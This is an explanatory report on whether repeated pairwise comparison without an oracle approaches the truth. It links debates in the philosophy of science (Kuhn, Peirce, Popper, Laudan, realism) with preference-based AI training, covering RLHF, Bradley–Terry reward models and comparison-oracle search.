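# Can repeated comparison without an oracle converge on the truth?

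## What it means to improve by comparison without an oracle

Repeated comparison is a way to improve at something when nobody can look up the right answer. Judges compare two candidates, keep the one they think is better, and compare it with the next rival. Scientific communities do roughly this when they give up one theory for another, and developers of AI language models do it when they train a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether such a process leads toward the truth, settles on something false, or goes in no particular direction.

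In one well-known round of comparison, eighteenth-century chemists chose between the theory that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston and the theory that it combines with oxygen from the air. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* how the evidence was split. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely addressed. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which of these mattered more, and competent chemists could differ without breaking any rule of their science. They eventually chose the oxygen theory, and the next generation used its terms to frame their questions.

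Experiments inform the choice between scientific theories but don't settle it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that scientists drop a major theory only when they accept another, after comparing both with nature and with each other. A bad fit with the facts is never enough by itself. Kuhn also called such theories "incommensurable", by which he meant that they share no neutral language, not that they can't be compared. Ernan McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, quotes Kuhn's reply that he had never doubted that comparisons were possible, or that theory choice needed them.

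In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results together. A reader can say which poem is better, but there is no correct poem to compare them with. In AI training, both answers usually come from the same model. A judge picks one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen one become more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next pair. The procedure is the same when the question has a right answer that the judge doesn't know. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

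### Settling down and getting it right

An oracle is a source of correct verdicts that a process can consult. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play video games, using choices between clips of the systems' behaviour. The robot clips lasted a second or two. In some runs, people made the choices. In others, a program with access to the task's true score always chose the clip that had earned more. This "synthetic oracle" didn't rate the clips individually, but it still counts as an oracle because its comparisons were always right. On most of the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful as one of the oracle's and equally useful. The researchers could measure this only because the tasks had a true score, which theories of combustion lack.

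External checks fall between an oracle and bare opinion. They are tests whose result does not depend on what the judge believes. Experiments are the obvious example in science. In AI training, a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum matches the known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because flattery cannot change a program's result. It reserves learned judgments for tasks like open-ended helpfulness, which no program can check. An external check need not be an oracle, since an experiment can refute a prediction and still leave chemists arguing about which theory to keep.

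A comparison loop is a process that proposes candidates, keeps the one its judge prefers, and starts the next round from there. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but the judge does not know this and prefers whichever of two guesses is closer to 7. A loop that starts at 2 might move to 5, then 6, then 7. Each step brings it closer to the right answer, but it stops at 7 because the judge prefers 7 to any other guess. A loop that starts at 13 might reach 10 and then move on to 8 and 7, because the judge counts each move as an improvement.

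Both loops converge, meaning that they settle on a stable result. If the judge's favourite number slipped a little after every round, the loop might never settle. The loop that passed through 10 also shows drift, which is movement away from the truth, or aimless movement, while each step looks like progress to the judge. At 7 both loops are in lock-in, meaning that they have settled on a false result that they can no longer leave by their own judgments. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell a loop that stopped at 7 from one that stopped at 10, because either record shows a run of improvements and then a champion that nothing beats. Evidence that a loop converges is therefore not yet evidence that it converges on the truth.

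Christiano and colleagues saw systems learn the wrong behavior from correct comparisons. In one variant of their experiment, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, with the synthetic oracle supplying the verdicts. Some systems trained on the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played rallies that repeated endlessly. The early clips had shown only part of what the true score rewarded.

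A rising score is more likely to mislead when the judge and the candidates share an origin. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion. If one family of models proposes the change, sets the target and gives the verdict, a rising score may reflect the family's growing agreement with itself rather than growing competence. They argue that science is reliable, when it is, because measurements and failed replications can overturn a conjecture regardless of what its proponents think.

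### Why trainers ask for comparisons

Trainers use comparisons for practical reasons that have little to do with truth. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments, explains them in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the website Arbital. Rating a single action of an AI system on a scale from 0 to 1 is very hard, he argues, because the right rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. The ratings must also register slight differences in quality, or the system gains nothing from small improvements, yet they must be extremely consistent, or noise hides those differences. Asking which of two actions is better avoids most of these problems. Christiano expects the advantage to be largest early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

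The experiments partly support him. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tried training their system on exact scores from the oracle instead of comparisons, which removed the human difficulty with scoring. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely. On the video games, neither method was consistently better.

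Comparisons can also run in a circle. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no best candidate, and a loop that keeps each winner may cycle forever. Christiano proposes treating the comparison as a two-player game in which each side puts forward a candidate and the preferred one wins. If this training converges, it converges on the game's equilibrium, a mixture of candidates that no single rival reliably beats. For a simple three-way circle, the mixture is one third of each, as in rock-paper-scissors. He thinks this is the only solution that could be sensible, though it may not be. The judges' preferences determine the equilibrium, so the truth affects it only as far as it has shaped those preferences.

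### From preferences to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot grade every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose, and use it to assign the scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early model InstructGPT, describes how to train a model using comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of its answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. They could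 repeat the ranking and training, but did little of this, and most of their comparisons came from the model before any reinforcement learning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, developers of commercial systems now usually repeat the process, updating both the preference data and the reward model. Some of the judges are now AI models too, which may introduce their own biases.

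InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure measures consistency among judges, and judges can agree on a mistake.

### Scores without a zero

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

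Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, which predict who will beat whom but don't measure how close anyone comes to perfect play.

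Here are two sets of scores for the same three answers. The lower row is the upper row minus 100.

| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| −97 | −99 | −100 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

Adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because the constant drops out when one score is subtracted from another. Comparisons can therefore fix the order of the candidates and the distances between them, but not a zero point. Suppose answers above zero are worth relying on and answers below it are not. In the upper row, A is well above zero. In the lower row, all three candidates are well below it, and no number of further comparisons among them would reveal this.

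Trainers set the zero point of the scores by convention. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to add up to zero. InstructGPT's zero at least corresponds to the contractors' usual standard, but it doesn't indicate correctness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends testing the model on comparisons held back from training and checking how systems trained with it behave. The held-back comparisons will show whether the model fits the judges' choices, but not whether the judges share an error.

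A gap of two points between A and B means that judges pick A about 88% of the time. It doesn't measure how much nearer A is to the truth, because an obvious slip in a minor detail can produce a wide gap, and a deep error that few judges notice produces a narrow one. Real choices also may not fit the formula. For instance, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which judges usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when choices don't fit, the target of training is the closest approximation the formula allows, with most weight on the pairs that judges saw most often.

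Comparisons between scientific theories also lack a zero point, even though scientists do not score theories this way. A community choosing among three theories that are all nearly right could leave the same record of preferences as one choosing among three that are all badly wrong.

### Where the positions part

Replacing one false theory with another can bring a community closer to the truth only if "closer to the truth" means something when neither theory is true. The chemists who chose oxygen made roughly this kind of replacement, since Lavoisier's version of the theory wrongly held that every acid contains oxygen. Karl Popper and Charles Peirce are the best-known defenders of the view that inquiry nears the truth, and Popper tried to define this closeness, which philosophers call truthlikeness. Without some such notion, the score in the formula may measure only what judges happen to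 favour.

Even if truthlikeness makes sense, judges have to detect it, and they judge using background theories they already accept, some of which are false. When Copernicus proposed that the earth moves, accepted physics put a motionless earth at the centre of things and used it to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Kuhn says that Ptolemy's older, earth-centred system was clearly more consistent with that physics. Copernicus's system was also no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Simplicity did favour Copernicus, but only in one sense: he needed one circle per planet to explain the rough features of planetary motion, where Ptolemy needed two. Calculating a planet's actual position took about as much work in either system. Kepler and Galileo gave that kind of simplicity great weight. Philosophers disagree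 about whether judges with false beliefs can generally be expected to rank theories well, or whether astronomy was fortunate to have those two.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about what bias does over many rounds. Random error is fairly harmless. If each round moves a theory one step forward or one step back, and a judge errs by chance 27 times in 100, the loop still gains 46 steps on average over 100 rounds. But if a judge keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of candidate, more rounds don't average it out. The winners of past rounds also help to form the judge of the next. Kuhn's example is the law of fixed proportions, which says that a compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. Before John Dalton's atomic theory, it was an occasional and doubtful experimental finding. Afterwards, chemists built it into the definition of a compound, and no experiment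 alone could have overturned it. In AI training, the link between winners and judge is tighter in self-rewarding methods, where the model that writes the answers also judges them. Optimists expect later rounds to expose the errors of earlier ones, while pessimists expect judges who have absorbed those errors to accept them.

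## The case that repeated comparison approaches the truth

The American logician and scientist Charles Peirce held that inquiry corrects its own mistakes. Any conclusion scientists reach along the way may be wrong, he wrote, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005), the philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this thesis, though she reports that both Peirce's followers and his critics have mostly thought he could not sustain it.

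Peirce broadened his claim over time, according to *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (Bakalis, 2010). At first he made it only for induction, by which he meant testing hypotheses by experiment. By 1903 he also included deduction, which draws predictions from hypotheses, and abduction, which comes up with hypotheses. He said the three together would lead inquirers from any starting beliefs, however mistaken, to knowledge of the truth. If he was right, experiment would eventually change the minds of judges who prefer 7, and their loops would end at 10.

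Peirce also defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end. If investigators do eventually agree, this definition seems to make the thesis true by definition. But he also held that real things are what they are regardless of anyone's opinion, so he still had to explain why investigators would end up describing those things and not a shared illusion.

### A method that corrects its own estimates

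Peirce had a proof for one kind of question. Suppose that a share w of the balls in an urn are white, and an inquirer who cannot see inside draws s balls at random, putting each one back. The inquirer takes the white share of the sample as an estimate of w. On average the estimate equals w, and its typical error (the standard deviation) is

√(w(1 − w) / s)

Quadrupling the sample size halves the typical error. The chance of missing w by more than a margin m is at most w(1 − w)/(s·m²), which falls toward zero as the sample size s grows, however small the margin. An inquirer who keeps drawing can therefore get as close to the true share as they like. If 60% of the balls are white, 99% of samples of 100 balls give an estimate within about 13 percentage points of the truth. With samples of 10,000 balls, the margin is about 1.3 points.

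Nobody tells the inquirer what w is, but each draw is a small external check, because the ball's color doesn't depend on what the inquirer believes. The proof depends on these checks continuing.

Whether repeated comparison approaches the truth also depends on how the inquirer collects the data. Peirce required samples to be at least roughly random and inquirers to choose the property to test before looking at the sample. Mayo illustrates the second rule with hormone replacement therapy. Suppose the therapy does nothing, and researchers search 20 measures of health for one on which treated women look better, then test that one on the same data. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one about 64% of the time, because the researchers had 20 chances to find a difference by luck.

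Peirce thought inquirers could often discover bias in data without knowing the right answers. In census returns, for example, far more men gave their age as 21 than as 20, although people otherwise tend to favour round numbers. Peirce concluded that some men under 21 were claiming to be older than they were. A statistician can estimate how many did so and correct the table without a list of true ages.

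He also had a more general safeguard. Mayo quotes him as arguing that samples drawn by different methods will probably err in different ways, so if they give nearly the same answer, that answer is probably near the truth. Agreement between people who use the same method is weaker evidence.

### From samples to theories

In *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected that Peirce had proved his thesis for proportions and then claimed it for science as a whole. Laudan argued that a self-correcting method must eventually expose a false hypothesis as false and must also supply a better one. Sampling does both, since the draws that discredit an old estimate also yield a new one. Testing a theory does only the first. For example, a chemist who refutes the phlogiston theory cannot derive the oxygen theory from the failed prediction.

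Mayo mentions a weaker version of the second condition in a note. Science might be unable to generate better theories but still be able to tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the current one. A comparison loop needs only this ability to compare, because candidates can come from anywhere, including guesswork, as long as the judge can rank them. Peirce's proof doesn't establish this weaker condition either.

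Mayo replies that the critics have misunderstood Peirce, who used "induction" to mean severe testing rather than collecting instances that fit a theory. By her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very likely have produced worse agreement if it were false. A closely related property is a test's power, the probability that it rejects a candidate that is in fact worse. Passing a test that would miss a certain flaw one time in a hundred is good evidence that the flaw is absent, but passing is weak evidence if the test would miss the flaw half the time.

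Suppose someone steps on ten well-calibrated scales at the start and end of a month, and all ten show no change. Mayo says this is good evidence of no weight gain, within the limits of the scales' sensitivity, because ten good scales are unlikely to all miss a real gain. An eleventh scale might improve the estimate, but we can draw the conclusion without it. She reads Peirce as claiming that inquirers can correct their errors now, with the data they have, and not merely that errors would disappear after infinitely many trials. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, adds the converse, drawing on well-known failures to replicate results in the social and biological sciences. A conjecture has passed no severe test if researchers keep it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it.

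A judge could also earn trust the way the scales do, without an oracle for every question. The scales' owner can check them against standard weights and then use them on objects of unknown weight. Mayo argues that supposing they work only when someone already knows the answer means imagining a demon bent on deceiving us. This argument is convincing for scales, which work the same way whether or not their owner knows the weight, but less convincing for judges of theories or of AI answers. Questions with known answers tend to be easier, so a judge could do well on them and badly on the rest without any deception.

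Mayo's reply is a good defence of experiments, but it narrows the thesis. Severe tests give scientists reliable answers to limited questions, such as whether an effect is real, whether an instrument is biased, or whether a treatment adds more than a certain amount of risk. These answers can accumulate even while large theories are replaced, and they can decide between two theories that disagree about the result of an experiment. But Laudan had asked about theories, and a collection of well-tested answers does not show that each large theory is closer to the truth than the one before.

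### Conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper also thought that science learns from its mistakes, but he did not promise that its method was reliable. He wanted scientists to propose theories that rule out a great deal, work out which observations would show them to be false, and then look hard for those observations. When a theory fails, scientists try another that avoids the failure and can be tested in new ways. Lakatos (1970) sums up the method as boldness in conjecture and austerity in refutation.

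The method relies on an asymmetry in logic. No number of successful predictions can prove a general theory, but one false prediction shows that the theory or an assumption behind the test is wrong. In 1919 British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted about twice as much bending as Newton's, and the astronomers reported a result close to Einstein's figure. They did not need to know the correct theory of gravity to see which prediction was less accurate.

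In practice this process involves comparison, because scientists may have reasons to keep using a theory that has failed. According to *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), they can reasonably use a refuted theory to make predictions, or because nothing better is available, but clinging to it is unscientific. Popper's view is therefore closer than one might expect to that of Kuhn, who said that scientists give up a major theory only when they accept another.

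Refutation alone does not bring science closer to the truth. If there are infinitely many possible false theories, scientists can eliminate a thousand and still have infinitely many left. Popper accepted part of this problem. As Mayo points out, he treated a theory's success in tests as a report on its past performance, which did not imply that it would keep succeeding, and he said he could not vouch for the reliability of his method. Even with a sound definition of truthlikeness, his method would only catch errors. Whether the surviving theories are closer to the truth depends on which theories scientists think of and how well their tests distinguish between them.

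### Closer than its rivals

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi makes a more modest claim in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*. He accepts that scientists can only rank the theories they have, and Peter Lipton's point that the best of these may still be unlikely to be true. But he thinks the ranking justifies believing that the top theory is closer to the truth than the theories ranked below it. He calls this closeness "comparative truth" and the position "relative realism".

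Mizrahi pictures eight theories in a line, with T1 farthest from the truth and T8 nearest. Scientists who test T2 against T3 can learn that T3 is closer, although five better theories lie beyond it. Suppose the line is split into two groups, T1 to T4 and T5 to T8. T4 wins in the first group and T8 wins in the second, and scientists who see only one group can't tell which one it is. Like the Bradley–Terry scores, these comparisons have no zero point, but Mizrahi thinks scientists can manage without one.

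It helps that a false theory can contain a good deal of truth. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox, believed that cowpox came from a disease of horses called grease and that one infection gave protection for life. He was wrong on both points, but right that cowpox could protect people from smallpox. Later doctors could keep his main discovery and drop his mistakes. Mizrahi prefers to call individual claims true or false and to judge whole theories only against one another.

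Mizrahi also defends scientists' ability to come up with good candidate theories. K. Brad Wray had argued that scientists are not especially prone to develop true theories, so there is little reason to think the one they favour is true. Mizrahi replies that chefs get better at making desserts through training and practice, though nobody supposes they have a special gift for deliciousness. Scientists likewise learn from their predecessors' failures and have instruments that their predecessors lacked. Mizrahi concedes that scientists could get better at developing theories without becoming good enough to find ones that are probably true.

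Scientists rank theories by how they perform in tests, but the theory that performs better is not necessarily closer to the truth. Mizrahi sometimes treats comparative truth as a matter of outperforming rivals in observation and experiment. If that is all it means, the inference from winning to comparative truth is safe, but we learn nothing about the world from it. If it means that the winner really is closer to the truth, he needs a reason to think that better test performance indicates greater closeness to the truth.

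Seungbae Park (2020), in *The Appearance and the Reality of a Scientific Theory*, imagines two collections of theories that nobody has thought of yet. Theories in the first collection that do better than their rivals are closer to the truth, while those in the second that do better are farther from it. Scientists who see only the success can't tell which collection their theory came from. Park also gives historical examples. Ptolemy considered a sun-centred system but chose an earth-centred one, which did better on the evidence he had. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought of heat as a fluid called caloric rejected the rival theory that heat is the motion of particles, again because their own theory was then more successful.

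Some rival theories can't be ranked. Park describes versions of Newton's mechanics that share the same laws and differ only in how fast the universe as a whole moves through absolute space. They make identical predictions, so none can be more successful than another, and relative realism gives no basis for judging which is closer to the truth.

Park is himself a realist who believes that the best of several successful theories is at least approximately true. He devised the two collections to show that Mizrahi cannot use unconceived theories as an objection to ordinary realism and then ignore a similar objection to relative realism. The mere possibility of misleading success proves little, since one can raise it against almost any inference. The historical examples are more serious, because they show that competent judges have sometimes ranked theories in the wrong order. But later scientists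 reversed both verdicts, so the examples are a stronger reason to distrust a single comparison than a long series of them.

### Finding the best point without scores

Mathematicians have shown that comparisons can guide a search even though they never reveal how good anything is. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) studies searches in which the only available information is which of two points is better. An example is finding the settings a taster likes best on a coffee machine with several dials, when the taster compares two cups at a time but never gives a cup a mark.

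All the settings that make coffee exactly as good as the current ones do form a surface. Quality changes fastest at right angles to this surface, and the method finds that direction by comparing the current settings with nearby ones. If one direction leads to better coffee and another to worse, a direction along the surface lies between them, and the method closes in on it by repeatedly halving the angle between the two. With d dials, it finds d − 1 such directions at right angles to one another. Only one line is at right angles to them all, and a final comparison shows which way along it the coffee improves. The method takes a step that way and starts again.

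Scheinberg and Xiong prove that this search gets within any chosen distance ε of the best point, in the sense that some point exactly as good as the current one lies that close to it. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons grows no faster than

d · D² / ε²

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best one. Halving ε makes this bound about four times as large. The search would take the same path under any scoring system that put the points in the same order, so it loses nothing by not having scores.

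The proof applies to convex problems. In the coffee example, this means that if two settings are both at least as good as the current one, so is any blend of the two. A convex problem has no false summits, which are points better than everything nearby but worse than something farther away. The proof also requires the surfaces to be fairly smooth and to curve more sharply near the best point. Nobody has shown that scientific theories meet these conditions, and it is hard to say what a blend of the phlogiston and oxygen theories would be.

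The larger assumption is that the "comparison oracle" always answers correctly, whereas optimists and pessimists disagree about how far real judges can be trusted to do so. "Correctly" here means in line with the preference that defines the problem, so an oracle for the preference for 7 would lead the search to 7.

A search can succeed even if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. If the judge is right with probability at least ½ + ν, where ν > 0, and its errors are independent, the searcher can repeat each comparison and go with the majority. Scheinberg and Xiong cite a result that the number of repetitions needed is on the order of 1/ν², multiplied by a factor that depends on the risk of error the searcher will accept. For example, a majority of 101 independent verdicts, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right about 98% of the time.

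### When good changes are rare

A simple model, made up for this report, shows how accurate a judge has to be. In each round, someone proposes a change to the current theory. The change would make the theory one step better with probability q and one step worse otherwise. A judge who is right with probability p then decides whether to accept the change.

The theory gains a step when the change is good and the judge recognises this, which happens with probability qp. It loses a step when the change is bad and the judge accepts it anyway, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − p). The expected change per round is the difference:

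qp − (1 − q)(1 − p) = p + q − 1

| Share of proposals that are good (q) | Judge's accuracy (p) | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | +0.08 |

When half the proposals are good, a judge who is right 60% of the time improves the theory by a tenth of a step per round. When only one proposal in ten is good, the same judge makes the theory worse by three tenths of a step per round, because there are so many bad proposals that the ones the judge accepts outnumber the good ones.

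Good changes probably become rarer as a theory improves, because people find the easy improvements first. If the judge gets no better, progress stops once q falls to 1 − p. Beyond that point, further changes tend to make the theory worse, so it hovers around a level that may be well short of the truth. A fixed rate of random error is enough to cause this, even if the judge is unbiased.

The model's assumption that every step is the same size is pessimistic. Real judges probably notice large errors more easily than small ones, so the bad changes they accept do less damage. But the optimistic case still depends on proposals or judges improving as the work gets harder. If scientists improve with practice as Mizrahi's chefs do, q will fall more slowly. Severe tests raise p, and at an accuracy of 98% the loop keeps gaining until fewer than one proposal in fifty is good.

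## The case that replacing theories is not movement toward the truth

The model of good and bad changes assumes that each change takes a theory one step toward the truth or one step away from it. Kuhn thought historians could describe scientific progress without assuming it has such a destination. At the end of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he compares it to evolution by natural selection. Many biologists before Darwin accepted that species change but thought the changes followed a plan that had existed from the beginning. In Darwin's theory, natural selection produced the eye and the hand without a plan or goal, by keeping whatever worked better at the time. Kuhn suggested that science likewise evolves from what a community already knows, not toward one complete and true account of nature.

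### Progress without a destination

Kuhn thought science looks like progress partly because the winners describe it. A scientific revolution ends in total victory for one side, which is very unlikely to call the result a step backward. The winners also train the next generation, whose textbooks present the past as a straight line to the present. Kuhn admitted that this resembles the rewritten history in Orwell's *1984*.

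But Kuhn also thought some of the progress was real. Scientists rarely accept a new theory unless it seems to solve a recognised problem that nothing else can solve, and seems likely to keep most of its predecessor's ability to solve problems. A community that chooses this way will lose some explanations, as chemists lost the phlogiston theory's account of why metals are alike, but over time it will solve more problems and solve them more precisely. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn called scientific development "unidirectional and irreversible", and said that an outsider could usually tell a later theory from an earlier one by its more accurate predictions and the number of problems it solved.

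Kuhn thought Newton's mechanics solved problems better than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's, but he could not find a consistent direction in scientists' beliefs about what the world contains. In some important respects, he wrote, Einstein's general theory of relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Falling bodies are a plausible example. Newton explained a stone's fall by a force pulling it down, while Aristotle and Einstein both thought a stone falls naturally, without such a force. If Kuhn is right, repeated comparison could produce theories that predict steadily better without describing the world more truly.

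A few reversals don't show that there is no overall direction, since successive theories can reverse on one question and still get closer to the truth on most others. Kuhn also had a more sweeping objection, which does not depend on history. He thought we can describe what is "really there" only in the terms of some theory, so we cannot compare a theory's contents with the world's. Anyone who accepts this will think it makes no sense to ask whether theories are getting closer to the truth about what exists. Kuhn acknowledged, though, that his account doesn't explain what about nature makes such a process work at all.

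### The argument from success

The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered in 1975 that any view other than scientific realism makes the success of science a miracle. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Musgrave sets out the argument in steps in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact. If all of a theory's observable predictions are correct, the best explanation is that the theory is true, because the main alternative, that things happen as if it were true, only restates that the predictions are correct. So it is reasonable to believe the theory, though it may still be false.

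William Newton-Smith applied similar reasoning to the replacement of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, he accepted that scientists will probably reject every current theory within a couple of centuries. But newer theories predict better than older ones, and he thought this improvement would be mystifying unless they also captured more of the truth. In the same way, the loop that went from 2 to 5 to 6 was wrong every time, but each step brought it closer to 10. The failure of past theories therefore doesn't refute Newton-Smith by itself. His critics also have to show that better predictions aren't a sign of being closer to the truth.

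Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tried to do that with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the caloric theory of heat, the phlogiston theory, and the theory that light is a vibration in an invisible medium called the optical ether. Laudan argued that a theory can't be even approximately true if the main things it describes don't exist. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no theory of genes could be close to the truth. Neither caloric nor the ether exists, so the theories that described them were not approximately true, yet they succeeded. Success therefore doesn't guarantee approximate truth, and if there are many such cases, it isn't even a good sign of it.

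Realists can remove some of the theories from this list. Musgrave points out that it is no surprise when a theory fits the facts scientists used to construct it. A straight line drawn through two measurements will fit both. Predicting a new fact is more impressive, and many of the old theories did little of this. But the ether theory did predict a new fact. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel used it to develop an account of light which implied that a small round disc's shadow should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters looked for the spot and found it. Realists also cannot dismiss the theory as the product of an immature science, since it belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics.

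Laudan also gives examples of better ideas that did badly. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly abandoned atoms because atomic theories explained so little. The theory of continental drift was unsuccessful for about thirty years, while geologists who thought the continents stayed in place did good work. These cases threaten comparison more than the ether does, because judges had both theories in front of them and for decades preferred the one that was wrong about the main point. Geologists eventually accepted that continents move, after supporters of the idea had substantially revised the theory.

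### Counting the failures

Philosophers often read Laudan's list as a "pessimistic induction": most successful theories of the past were false, so most of today's probably are too. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose main objects we still believe in, one could find six whose main objects we no longer believe in.

Even if the ratio is right, Peter Lewis showed that success could still be good evidence of truth. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which only 20 are true. All the true theories succeed, as do 49 of the false ones, or 5%. Most of the 69 successful theories are false, but success has raised a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. If 200 of the 1,000 were true and the success rates were the same, 40 false theories would succeed, and 83% of the successful theories would be true. Lewis's argument defends success as evidence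 of truth, but it doesn't show that today's theories are true, because nobody knows what share of proposed theories are true.

Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked examples with a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted about 72% of them, had abandoned 15%, and were debating the rest. Random sampling is better than choosing famous failures, but this survey measures whether scientists accept a theory, not whether it is true. In a similar survey in 1850, the ether theory of light would have been among the accepted theories.

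Ludwig Fahrbach argued that the famous failed theories are too old to be representative. The amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so most of it is recent, and he thinks scientists have abandoned almost none of their best theories from the last 50 to 80 years. K. Brad Wray replied that people could have said the same in 1890 or 1950. If output doubles every 20 years, then in any year about 94% of all the work done so far is less than 80 years old. Realists therefore need some reason besides this growth to think that today's theories are safer than those of 1890.

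One such reason is that scientists build new theories to avoid the failures of old ones. Mizrahi quotes the philosopher Alexander Bird, who compares the pessimistic induction to arguing that nobody will ever run 100 metres in under 9.5 seconds because nobody has yet. Each record encourages rivals to train better, so past times are a poor guide to future ones. Bird is right that theories are not independent random draws. But his analogy works because a stopwatch measures every runner on the same scale. Scientists can check that a new theory avoids the known failures of the old one, but they have no comparable way to measure how far it still is from the truth.

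### The parts that did the work

A false theory may also succeed because part of it is true. Musgrave's example is the planets farther from the sun than the earth, which sometimes appear to move backward across the sky because the earth overtakes them on its yearly orbit. Ptolemy thought the earth stood still, but he gave each of these planets an extra circular motion that took exactly one year. Although he was wrong about what was moving, he correctly described how the earth, the sun and the planets move relative to one another, and that was enough to predict the backward motion.

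Stathis Psillos developed this idea into a reply to Laudan. He argued that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that later theories have generally kept those parts. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Newton's formula for the speed of sound. Newton's formula gave about 280 metres per second in air at freezing point, but the true speed is about 330. Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses the air, which warms it, and that the heat has no time to escape before the wave moves on. He believed in caloric, and thought compression warmed the air by releasing caloric that had been latent in it. But his calculation depended only on the warming, which physicists still accept.

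Under Psillos's test, roughly, an assumption deserves credit for a prediction if the rest of the theory could not produce the prediction without it and no other reasonable assumption could replace it. Timothy Lyons objected that whether a substitute exists has no bearing on whether scientists actually used the assumption. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have since proposed a narrower rule, under which an assumption gets no credit if it helps only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. For example, "compression squeezes out caloric" implies "compression warms air", so only the second earns credit. Psillos writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Dana Tulodziecki and Florian Boge have offered cases that this rule may not handle either, including the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

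Vickers also noticed that the rule might remove too much, because one can often weaken an assumption until only its mathematics remains and still derive the prediction.

### From Fresnel to Maxwell

Some realists claim only that the mathematics of a good theory survives when the theory is replaced. In 1900 Henri Poincaré told a congress of physicists that the public saw theories fall one after another, "ruins accumulated on ruins", and wrongly concluded that the theories were useless. He thought the relations in a good theory survive even when scientists change their minds about which things are related. John Worrall revived this view in 1989 as structural realism. Both relied on Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, which later reappeared unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

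When a ray of light in air hits a sheet of glass, part of it reflects and part enters the glass. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the corresponding angle inside the glass. In the simplest case, the light vibrates parallel to the surface. Call the sizes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted vibrations I, R and X.

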